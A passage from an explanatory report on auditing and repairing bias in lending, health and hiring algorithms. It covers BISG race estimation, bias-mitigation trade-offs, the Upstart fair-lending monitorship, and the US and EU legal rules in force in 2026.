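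Some auditors set a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares error rates only for groups with at least 30 people who had the outcome and 30 who did not. It also reports that running the same models under different numerical settings, which can slightly alter a score, changed some pass-or-fail verdicts. Of the 17 verdicts whose confidence interval included the pass mark, 6 changed, while none of the other 43 did. A "pass" can therefore depend on a detail unrelated to fairness, so an auditor should always publish the confidence interval with it.

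A hospital with too few cases can combine data from several years or pool its data with other hospitals, as in the last row of the table. It can also consider other evidence, such as which inputs the model uses and how staff respond to its warnings. Auditors who test many groups may find gaps that don't exist. If there are 20 groups and no real gaps, testing each one at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average.

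Roy and colleagues list three reasons an audit might find nothing, all of which produce the same printed result: there is no gap, the auditor looked at the wrong inputs, or the group was too small.

They also tested a monitor that tracks the gap between groups after release and raises an alarm when the gap appears to have shifted. An alarm level tuned on one set of artificial patients produced false alarms in some other sets and missed real changes in others. A hospital that adopts such a monitor should probably set the alarm level with its own data.

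### Estimating race from surname and address

Most of these checks require each person's race, which many organizations don't record. American auditors often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighborhoods. Meta announced a system based on BISG to reduce racial bias in how it delivers advertisements, as part of a settlement with two federal departments, according to *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023). The formula is

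P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(race | place).

Suppose 0.2% of Black people and 0.1% of White people have a certain surname, and a neighborhood is 30% Black and 70% White. Multiplying each group's surname rate by its share of the neighborhood gives 0.0006 and 0.0007, so a resident with that surname has a 46% chance of being Black. In a neighborhood that is 80% Black and 20% White, the chance is 89%.

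The formula assumes that, within each racial group, surnames are spread evenly across neighborhoods. That assumption fails if Vietnamese families cluster in one Asian neighborhood and Indian families in another. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census also often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many of their rarer names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) reports that estimates are worse for younger people and describes a version that adds first names.

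Even good estimates of applicants' race can produce a bad estimate of the gap in refusal rates between racial groups. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants, a gap of 10 percentage points. All the applicants live in one neighborhood, and their surnames divide them into two sets of 1,000.

| Set of surnames | Chance of being Black | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 18% |
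| Second | 20% | 12% |

An auditor who treats everyone in the first set as Black and everyone in the second as White will find a gap of 6 points. The gap is only 3.6 points if the auditor instead counts each applicant as partly Black and partly White, in proportion to the probabilities, even though this method seems more careful. Both methods mix the groups, which makes the groups look more alike.

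The auditor can recover the true gap by solving two equations. If *b* and *w* are the refusal rates for Black and White applicants, then 0.8*b* + 0.2*w* = 18% and 0.2*b* + 0.8*w* = 12%, so *b* is 20% and *w* is 10%. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) develops this idea into a general method called BIRDiE. The method assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. A loan officer who treats applicants worse because of their names would violate that assumption.

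Estimated race can also exaggerate a gap. If a lender refuses more people of every race in mostly Black neighborhoods, BISG will label many White residents there as Black, and an analysis using those labels will attribute their refusals to race. Recorded race contains errors too. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which police officers recorded people's race inconsistently, except for those they recorded as Black.

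### Fairness as a debt

Programmers call the extra work that a shortcut creates later "technical debt." A team that releases messy code early works more slowly until it rewrites the code, much as a borrower pays interest until the loan is repaid. *Software Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Freire and Fronchetti, 2024) extends the idea to biased software. It reviews 39 studies and identifies eight root causes of this bias.

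| Root cause | How bias enters | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Technical or interface choices that favor some users | 14 |
| Training | Inaccurate or unrepresentative data | 10 |
| Model | Systematic errors in the model | 9 |
| Cognitive | Developers' own preconceptions | 5 |
| Historical | Patterns from past decisions | 3 |
| Requirements | Specifications that overlook some users | 3 |
| Testing | Tests that don't look for unfairness | 3 |
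| Societal | Discriminatory norms in society | 2 |

The list is a reasonable set of prompts, but its categories overlap, since past discrimination could count as historical, societal or training bias. It also has no separate entry for a badly chosen target or for how people use a finished score, though problems of these kinds caused some of the best-documented failures in hospitals and courts.

The comparison with debt is right in that problems become harder to fix the longer they are left. Changing a target during planning might take one meeting, but changing it after hundreds of hospitals have organized their programs around the score is a major project. The term also gives engineers a familiar way to ask managers for time to fix a problem.

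But the comparison with debt is weakest on the point De Souza Santos and colleagues emphasize, that the harm falls on society. A borrower pays the interest on an ordinary debt, whereas patients are the ones harmed when software overlooks their illness. A company that considers only its own costs might never find it worthwhile to fix the software. Technical debt can also be a good investment if a team manages it well, but nobody should apply that reasoning to a lender that wants to launch a discriminatory model now and fix it next year.

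Teams also usually know when they take a shortcut, but the developers who predicted health costs were following standard industry practice and had no reason to record a debt. No one yet has a way to measure such a debt, and the researchers leave that for future work. The metaphor helps explain why early checks save money, but a team can't use it to decide what to check or to work out how much harm a fault does.

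### Fairness hazard analysis

Safety engineers look for hazards in a chemical plant before anyone builds it. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to decisions about people. Analysts first draw the whole process, including the steps that people carry out. They then look for ways each step could treat someone unfairly, using prompts that include the eight root causes. Finally, they rate the impact and likelihood of each hazard and propose a change to the process.

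A hospital could have used this method before it bought the care-management software. At the step "rank patients by predicted cost," an analyst might have asked which patients cost less than their illness would suggest. The problem's impact would be "high," and its likelihood would be "systemic" because the problem is built into the ranking. In the method's risk table, that combination is "critical."

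Broccia and colleagues tested the method on hiring at a machinery manufacturer and a university. They found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, affecting about 27% of the elements in its hiring process, and 14 at the university, affecting about 17%. Some were easy to overlook. For example, university staff used a language model to write interview questions, so a candidate who practiced with the same model might have an advantage.

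Two analysts worked separately before comparing notes. Only 7 of the 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 6 of the 14 at the university were found by both, so a single analyst would have missed several. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate searches, and the same calculation suggests about 17 hazards at each organization. That is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things. The university's staff did point out another problem, involving informal arrangements outside the official process.

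Staff at both organizations considered most of the hazards realistic. The manufacturer's representative agreed that a résumé's layout could influence reviewers but rejected a standard application form as too impersonal. The university's staff rejected the claim that nobody oversaw its hiring process, because someone already did.

This is encouraging evidence that the method helps people notice problems, but it comes from only three staff members. The researchers did not test whether other analysts would rate the hazards the same way or measure whether hiring became fairer. The method still deserves a trial in lending or health care, since it costs little and covers the early stages, which most researchers neglect.

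### What practitioners do

*Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 22 software professionals about how they deal with bias. The professionals usually noticed bias when results did not match reality or a system worked less well for some people. One recalled that "our model only recognized actions performed by white people." They responded by collecting more varied data, retraining models, bringing in people from different backgrounds and reviewing the ethics of a project. One described a problem found after release as "crisis management."

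Their projects involved sign-language translation, energy, education and facial recognition. Users can see when a translation program fails them, but a hospital may not learn for a year that its software overlooked a patient. Waiting for results that look wrong is therefore a much worse way to find errors in scoring systems than in translation programs.

Researchers have produced few finished alternatives. Nepomuceno and Petrillo mapped 95 studies and rated each on a nine-point scale of technological readiness. Fifty were at levels 3 to 5, from proof of concept to early validation, and only 11 reached levels 8 or 9, where a technology is ready for regular use. Universities and research centers produced 82 of the studies without authors from industry.

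### Test data without their context

Researchers usually demonstrate a new fairness method on public data. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed 558 articles. The datasets that appeared most often were Adult, a set of American census records (118 articles), ProPublica's COMPAS data (81) and German Credit (35).

| Dataset | What researchers predict | Main faults |
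|---|---|---|
| Adult | Whether someone earned over $50,000 in 1994 | No real decision depends on this prediction, and results change with the income cutoff |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant was arrested again | Arrests stand in for crimes, and the records contain selection errors |
| German Credit | Whether a borrower from 1973–75 repaid on time | It covers only people who got a loan, and nobody can recover their sex |

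The last fault has undermined years of research using the German Credit dataset. The dataset has one column for both sex and marital status, and one of its codes covers single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. Researchers kept extracting "sex" from this column even after a corrected description appeared in 2019. Eight of the 20 systems in the Themis study used this dataset, so their gender results are unreliable. The decision tree described above used census data, so it does not have this problem.

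Bao and colleagues object to using the COMPAS dataset as a general test of fairness methods, because better results on it do not establish that defendants would be treated more fairly. An algorithm that equalizes error rates on this dataset equalizes errors in predicting arrests, but its errors in predicting crime may remain as unequal as before. The two-year records also include arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, which are weak evidence of risk before trial. And the data do not show how a judge would respond to the new scores.

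ProPublica's files also contain the selection mistake that Barenstein reported in 2019, yet *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) describes its benchmark datasets, including COMPAS, as needing no further cleaning.

Chance can also skew comparisons between models. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports that individual models trained on the COMPAS data had very different error rates for each group. Combining many models averaged out most of the unfairness, leaving a gap in false positive rates of about 2 to 3 percentage points. A new method may therefore beat a single ordinary model only because that model happened to be unusually unfair. Researchers trained these models themselves, so the result does not change the gap in the real COMPAS scores.

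Better data are available. *Retiring Adult* (2021) introduced newer census datasets to replace Adult, and *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson and Fabris, 2025) offers 44 documented datasets with software for processing them consistently. Researchers can also create artificial data with a known bias and test whether a method finds it, though a method that works on artificial data may fail on data about real people.

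So far, these alternatives have supplemented the old datasets more than they have replaced them. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) and *Where to Intervene?* (2026) use newer census data alongside Adult and COMPAS, while *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) uses only Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset. Newer census records solve only part of the problem, because the task is still to predict whether someone earns more than a certain amount, which is not a decision that any lender, hospital or court makes.

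## Ways to repair a biased system and what they cost

When a test shows an unjustified gap, the best repair is usually to remove its cause, as a new target did for the care-management score and new equations did for kidney tests. When developers can't find or remove the cause, they can reduce the gap directly by changing the training data, the training process or the use of the finished scores.

### One lender, three corrections

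Suppose a lender wants to predict who will pay on time. It has records of 200 past borrowers, and its only input is the type of credit file.

| Credit file | Group A: people (paid on time) | Group B: people (paid on time) | Both groups: paid on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, no missed payments | 60 (48) | 20 (16) | 80% |
| Short, no missed payments | 10 (5) | 40 (18) | 46% |
| Missed payments | 30 (7) | 40 (6) | 19% |
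| **All** | **100 (60)** | **100 (40)** | **50%** |

The lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of paying on time, so only people with long, clean files get loans.

**Reweighting** changes how much each record counts in training. The weight for people in group *g* with outcome *y* is

*w* = (*n_g* × *n_y*) / (*n* × *n_gy*),

where *n* is the number of records, *n_g* the number in the group, *n_y* the number with the outcome, and *n_gy* the number with both. Here, members of group A who paid on time get a weight of 0.83 and those who paid late get 1.25. In group B the weights are the other way round. With these weights, the two groups have equal rates of on-time payment. The estimate for short, clean files rises from 46% to 52%, so the lender now approves them. But that estimate is too high, since only 46% of these people actually paid on time.

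**A penalty** makes the training process count group gaps as well as mistakes. The developers look for the model with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × gap in approval rates,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. This table uses a λ of 0.1.

| Who gets a loan | Error rate | Gap, in points | Error rate + 0.1 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, clean files | 26% | 40 | 30% |
| All clean files | 28% | 10 | 29% |
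| Everyone | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The second rule wins. With a λ above 2.2, the lender would approve everyone, which closes the gap but makes the model useless.

With **separate thresholds**, the lender keeps the same model but lowers group B's cutoff until both groups have the same approval rate. At 45%, it approves group B's short, clean files but still refuses group A's.

| Method | Group A approved | Group B approved | People misjudged |
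|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60% | 20% | 52 |
| Reweighting or penalty | 70% | 60% | 56 |
| Separate thresholds | 60% | 60% | 56 |

Separate thresholds close the gap completely, but two people with the same file can get different decisions because they belong to different groups. This method also works on a vendor's finished model, whereas the other two require access to the model's training. When no pair of cutoffs gives equal rates, some software decides some cases at random. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found that one such tool gave different results on identical runs until he set a fixed random seed.

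### How often corrections work

*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) tested 17 methods on eight decision tasks. The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of the tests and significantly reduced predictive performance in 53%. In 25% of the tests, both fairness and performance got worse. No method was best in every test, so a team has to try several on its own data.

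The average loss of accuracy is often small. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested 11 methods in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* and found an average loss of about 2%. But other measures of performance can fall much more than accuracy does. When one penalty method corrected for two protected attributes at once, accuracy fell by 1.6%, while the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases the model finds, fell by 10.4%.

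The same study measured how correcting for only one attribute, such as sex, affected the gap for another, such as race. The gap for the second attribute grew in 57.5% of tests on average, but random changes would widen a gap about half the time. A better indication of harm is that the increase was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of tests. That figure was only 2.5% for reweighting but above 60% for three other methods.

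One of those three reverses uncertain decisions in favor of women and against men. Many of the uncertain cases are non-white men and white women, so correcting for sex refuses more non-white men and approves more white women, which widens the racial gap. Newer methods may do less of this harm. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* reports that several, including its own, increased bias on the second attribute by no more than 5%.

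A correction can also hurt a group that nobody recorded. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of salaries that are lower both for women and for people who look after children. A correction based only on gender could disadvantage men who look after children.

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined who loses when the gap between groups narrows. They tested eight bias-reduction methods on 32 tasks, each involving one protected attribute. The disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of the 256 method-task combinations, and the advantaged group's fell significantly in 52%. On average, reweighting raised the disadvantaged group's rate from 34.8% to 38.5% and lowered the advantaged group's from 48.9% to 44.6%. Earlier studies of image and language models had found that gaps narrowed because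 the models got worse for everyone.

The researchers also tried applying a correction only to the disadvantaged group. This helped that group without lowering the other's results, and it selected only about one more person in 100 than the usual version. A lender might be able to make those extra loans, but a hospital program with a fixed number of places has to turn away someone else for each extra patient it selects.

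Separate thresholds seem to help most when the original gap is large. Across eight evaluations, Narla found that they narrowed 9 of 14 gaps above 20 percentage points but widened 3 of 4 gaps below 5 points. Four is a very small sample, and a gap that starts near zero has little room to shrink. The five failures among the large gaps disappeared when he either left out very small groups or set the thresholds on data the model had not trained on, so they may be due more to careless testing than to the method.

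Most of these comparisons rely on old, flawed datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, and some don't include a strong ordinary model. In tests on image data, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat methods designed for fairness.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse 100 creditworthy applicants and make no other mistakes. The first relies on the length of a person's credit history, and 70 of the people it wrongly refuses belong to group B. The second relies on rent payments, and only 50 of the people it wrongly refuses belong to group B. The lender can switch to the second model and narrow the gap between groups without losing any accuracy.

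Developers often have a choice between models of similar accuracy because many different patterns can fit a limited set of records about equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that the least discriminatory model is hard to find, but that with some effort a developer can almost certainly find one that is less discriminatory than the first one built. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) says that developers can often build a large set of equally accurate models and choose one with a smaller disparate impact.

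To search for a less discriminatory alternative, a team trains many models with different inputs and settings, discards those that predict too poorly, and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups. It should then test that model on new data, because the best of several hundred may have looked fair by luck. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) notes that developers can see how models disagree only on the labeled data they have.

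The hardest question is how much less accurate an alternative model can be and still be good enough. Upstart and the monitor that examined its lending model disagreed about this.

### The complaint about Upstart

Upstart's online platform uses machine learning to approve and price loans for banks and other lenders. It opened in 2014 with the stated aim of serving people with little credit history, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). The platform's unusual inputs included the applicant's education.

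The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested Upstart's public rate checker with invented borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. The loan was for $30,000, according to WSHU (2020). According to the center's *New Report Finds Educational Redlining Penalizes Borrowers Who Attended Community Colleges* (2020), a graduate of Howard University, where 89% of students are Black, would pay $3,499 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, where 59% are Latino, would pay at least $1,724 more.

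This is strong evidence that the choice of college affected the price. But a comparison of three colleges can't show how the model treated Black or Latino applicants overall, and Upstart disputed the conclusions. Senator Warren's office presumed in a review that Howard's lower average admission test scores explained the difference. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center (2020), it and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, wrote to Upstart in July 2020 that its algorithm likely violated two fair lending laws.

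Upstart stopped grouping colleges by test scores and began grouping them by their graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for these colleges, Upstart treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. Howard meets the 80% condition, but New Mexico State, the other college in the complaint, does not.

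In December 2020 the three parties appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), the firm had to look for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain" the model's predictiveness. The parties later disagreed about what that required.

### What the monitor found

Relman Colfax (2021) found that the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, which was low enough for the monitor to search for an alternative. The comparison did not account for creditworthiness, so it did not establish discrimination. The monitor also found no single input that was a close proxy for race, but it could not test whether combinations of inputs were.

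The monitor found differences in Upstart's interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but they were too small to meet its standard for further review. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of government affairs, overstated this result when he later said the monitor had confirmed that the model "does not lead to pricing disparities" (quoted in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024)).

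Relman Colfax (2022) then searched for alternative models by removing different combinations of inputs and adjusting the training settings. Most candidates predicted too poorly or did not narrow the gap. Relman Colfax focused on two, called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Change from Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Black applicants' approval rate relative to white applicants' | higher | higher, reaching at least 90% |
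| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor withheld the exact approval rates to protect Upstart's business information, so outsiders can't calculate how much fairness would improve for each added point of error. The monitor considered Model 2 a likely viable alternative and would not have recommended Model 4. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended that the company use the same method on future versions.

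### How much accuracy a lender should give up

The monitor accepted an alternative model if its average error was within the range of uncertainty around the existing model's average, 10 points in either direction. Upstart instead tested both models on the same data and checked whether one consistently did better. An alternative could therefore pass the monitor's test but do consistently worse than the existing model in Upstart's.

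| Test set | Existing model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 305 | 5 |
| 2 | 330 | 335 | 5 |
| 3 | 270 | 274 | 4 |
| 4 | 310 | 316 | 6 |
| 5 | 290 | 294 | 4 |
| **Average** | **300** | **304.8** | **4.8** |

The monitor would accept the alternative because 304.8 lies between 290 and 310. Upstart would reject it because it did worse on all five test sets.

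Upstart's method is better for telling which model is more accurate, because a difficult test set raises both models' errors and the comparison cancels that out. But neither this method nor the monitor's range shows whether a difference of 4.8 points matters. With 15 test sets instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points, although the alternative would cost lenders just as much.

A lender could instead decide in advance how large a loss of accuracy it will tolerate. According to the monitor, some lenders already accept a drop of up to 5% in a measure of accuracy before they rebuild a model, and they apply the same limit when they consider less discriminatory alternatives.

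The estimated 3.6% loss of profit is also uncertain because it assumes that the existing model's predictions are exactly right, so approving people whom that model rates as too risky will look like a mistake. In a separate experiment, an alternative did 8.9 points worse than a comparison model on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences may not last, though the test was not entirely fair because the monitor had used some later data to choose the alternative's inputs.

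Upstart adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations but rejected this one. It argued that its lenders and investors are highly sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax replied that developers had built the existing model to score well on that measure, so alternatives will often score slightly worse. A lender that insists on equal performance will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing could become "window-dressing." The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. Upstart said its own search method could substantially reduce gaps, but the monitor did not verify this.

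### Objections and replies

Equalizing results can harm the group it is meant to help. In the invented example, each correction gives loans to 40 more members of group B, of whom 18 pay on time and 22 do not. Those 22 may face fees and a worse credit record. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing error rates can hurt members of every group, and the estimates from Broward County suggest it can also reduce public safety.

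This is a good reason to test a correction for harm before adopting it, but not to reject every correction. Relman Colfax found that Model 2 identified likely defaulters as well as Upstart's existing model did. Model 4 missed more of them but mislabeled fewer people who would have repaid. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

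Thresholds that differ by race may also be unlawful, like the use of race as an input to a credit model. Reweighting, penalties and searches for alternatives can avoid this problem by using race only during development. The finished model then gives the same answer to any two people with the same inputs, whatever their race. A critic can still object that the developers chose the model partly for its effect on racial groups.

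Repairing a score also leaves unequal conditions in place. Upstart called approval gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores," according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. No lending model can undo those inequities, but a lender choosing between two models with nearly equal accuracy can still pick the one that refuses fewer creditworthy Black applicants.

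The objection is stronger when a correction hides a fault that developers could fix. A hospital that predicts spending could lower the threshold for Black patients until both groups had equal shares of places in its care program, but it would still choose the Black patients with the highest expected costs and could miss sicker ones.

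## What the law requires of lenders, hospitals and courts

Under a private agreement, Upstart let a monitor search for fairer versions of its lending model. American credit law never explicitly required such a search, but from 1977 a federal regulation gave lenders a reason to do one. A lender could be liable for a neutral practice that harmed a protected group if a less harmful practice would have met the same business need just as well. The federal government dropped that standard in July 2026.

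Other laws still apply, but most require notices and records rather than comparisons of results between groups. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status | What they must test | What they must record or disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Lenders | In force, but its regulation has excluded disparate impact since July 21, 2026 | Nothing specific | Reasons for a refusal; applications, usually for 25 months |
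| Fair Housing Act (US) | Mortgage lenders, among others | In force, including disparate impact | No set test, though an unjustified gap can be illegal | Nothing specific to software |
| Section 1557 rule (US) | Hospitals, doctors and health insurers with federal funding | Duty began May 1, 2025; enforcement uncertain | Whether tools use race, sex, age or similar inputs | No set record |
| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Developers and users | Starts January 1, 2027 | No comparison between groups | Known limitations, notices and explanations; records for three years |
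| AI Act, high-risk duties (EU) | Developers and users | Start December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Data for bias; the system's accuracy | Technical file for ten years, automatic logs, instructions |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Organizations that decide by software alone | In force | No comparison between groups | The logic behind a decision |

### The credit rule of April 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, used to recognize disparate impact, also called the "effects test." The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, a rule published on April 22, 2026. A neutral practice now violates the regulation only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending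 to favor or harm a protected group.

Suppose a company that makes personal loans has two equally accurate models and keeps the one that wrongly refuses more Black applicants. That choice could be illegal under the old text, but under the new one it is legal unless someone can prove that the company meant to disadvantage Black applicants. Such proof will be rare, because a model can produce a racial disparity that nobody intended or even noticed.

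The change carries out Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, in which President Trump set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of which opposed it, and adopted it unchanged.

The bureau bases its case on the wording of the credit law. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to motives, if that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, but the credit law has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the 1977 regulation, relied on reports from congressional committees, one of which invited courts to look at the effects of a lender's practices.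 The bureau replies that those reports are not part of the statute Congress enacted.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, reads the same words as covering disparate impact. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), it points out that the Supreme Court used similar language in *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the credit law. Congress later amended the law several times without excluding disparate impact. Other critics argued that some violations must be unintentional, because punitive damages under the law depend partly on how far a violation was intentional. The bureau answers that this provision may only distinguish degrees of intent.

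The hardest precedent for the bureau is another part of *Inclusive Communities*. The section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans has no phrase about consequences, yet the Court held that it includes disparate impact. The bureau attributes that holding to nearby provisions, such as an exemption for appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that the lack of such a phrase does not by itself exclude disparate impact.

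The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. By the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have assumed that it does and two have accepted this with little analysis. Although the bureau's critics have the better argument from history, the bureau has the better one from the text. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a blog for lenders' lawyers, predicts that the present Supreme Court will prefer the textual argument, and it may well be right.

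Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and another nonprofit filed the first in Washington, D.C., on May 27, with BLDS, a statistics firm, and SolasAI, a software developer, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are scheduled through January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC, which has criticized the rule, is helping to represent them.

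The two sides also disagree about what the effects test does in practice. The bureau argues that the test pushes lenders to consider race when choosing policies, which may conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that it burdens developers of AI models that could expand credit. Critics reply that the test matters most for such models, because intent is so hard to prove. Coots and colleagues' audit of an online lender supports the critics' point, because the lender appeared to overestimate women's risk, and a law limited to intent would not cover that.

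Lenders asked the bureau to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race to check their decisions, but it declined to add such guidance. The law firm Husch Blackwell nevertheless takes the rule as a signal that lenders can continue, and advises them to keep their testing in place (*CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). That advice is sensible given the other laws lenders face.

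### Loans that other laws still cover

Disparate impact remains illegal under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, refinancing and home equity loans. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own regulation on disparate impact, but an agency cannot undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act prohibits it. The credit rule therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small business loans (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026).

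State law fills part of that gap. New Jersey has adopted detailed regulations that apply disparate impact to lending, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law can cover unintended effects. By contrast, Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans systems developed with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent.

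In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance, the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They wrote that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite civil rights laws, and that disparate impact remains enforceable in areas including lending and health care. They created no new duties but warned companies that their states intend to use their powers. Massachusetts had already used its powers in a settlement with Earnest, which requires yearly tests of the company's models. A national lender that stops testing because of the federal rule would take a considerable risk in these states.

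Lenders nationwide must still tell rejected applicants the reason for the decision. A reason such as "short credit history" can help an applicant correct an error or improve an application, but it doesn't show whether the model weighs the length of credit history fairly across groups.

### Hospitals and their decision tools

Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools," a term that covers both machine-learning models and printed flowcharts. Providers must make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

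The duty falls on the provider rather than on the company that built the tool. The rule does not require a particular test, and what counts as reasonable depends partly on the provider's size and on what the developer disclosed. A small clinic may have little evidence about whether a tool discriminates if the developer never compared its results between groups.

A search of this kind would have found the old kidney formula because race was one of its inputs. It would also have found the care-management score, but only because that score used age and sex. A hospital that checked how the software treated older people and women could still have missed its main fault, the choice of what to predict. The general ban covers that fault too, but the duty to search does not require a hospital to check whether patients of different races with the same score are equally ill.

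It is unclear how actively the Department of Health and Human Services enforces these rules. The 2025 executive order directs all federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. A complaint about a formula that openly uses race would probably fare better than one about a neutral score, since the first may involve disparate treatment. Patients may not be able to sue over disparate impact themselves, because the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot bring such claims under the 1964 law on which section 1557 bases its ban on race discrimination.

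### Colorado's retreat from testing

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, which would have required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on May 14. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the impact assessments that the old one required (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

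The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers software that materially influences decisions about lending, health care, insurance, jobs, housing, education and public benefits. Developers must describe the training data, intended uses and known limitations to their customers, and tell them about significant updates. A lender or hospital must notify people that it uses such software and, within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, explain the software's role in plain language.

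The developer's duty is weak because it covers only "known" limitations. A company has to disclose a racial gap in its model's errors only if it has checked for one and found it. Existing discrimination laws still give companies a reason to check, but the new law adds little to that reason.

People can also correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable." The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the software's output, and must have the power to overrule it. Many reviewers work under worse conditions, but the record of doctors and bail judges gives little reason to expect reviewers to correct most errors.

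Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must first give a company 60 days to fix a fixable violation, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The start date could be delayed because a lawsuit by the AI company xAI is still pending, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

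### Risk scores in criminal courts

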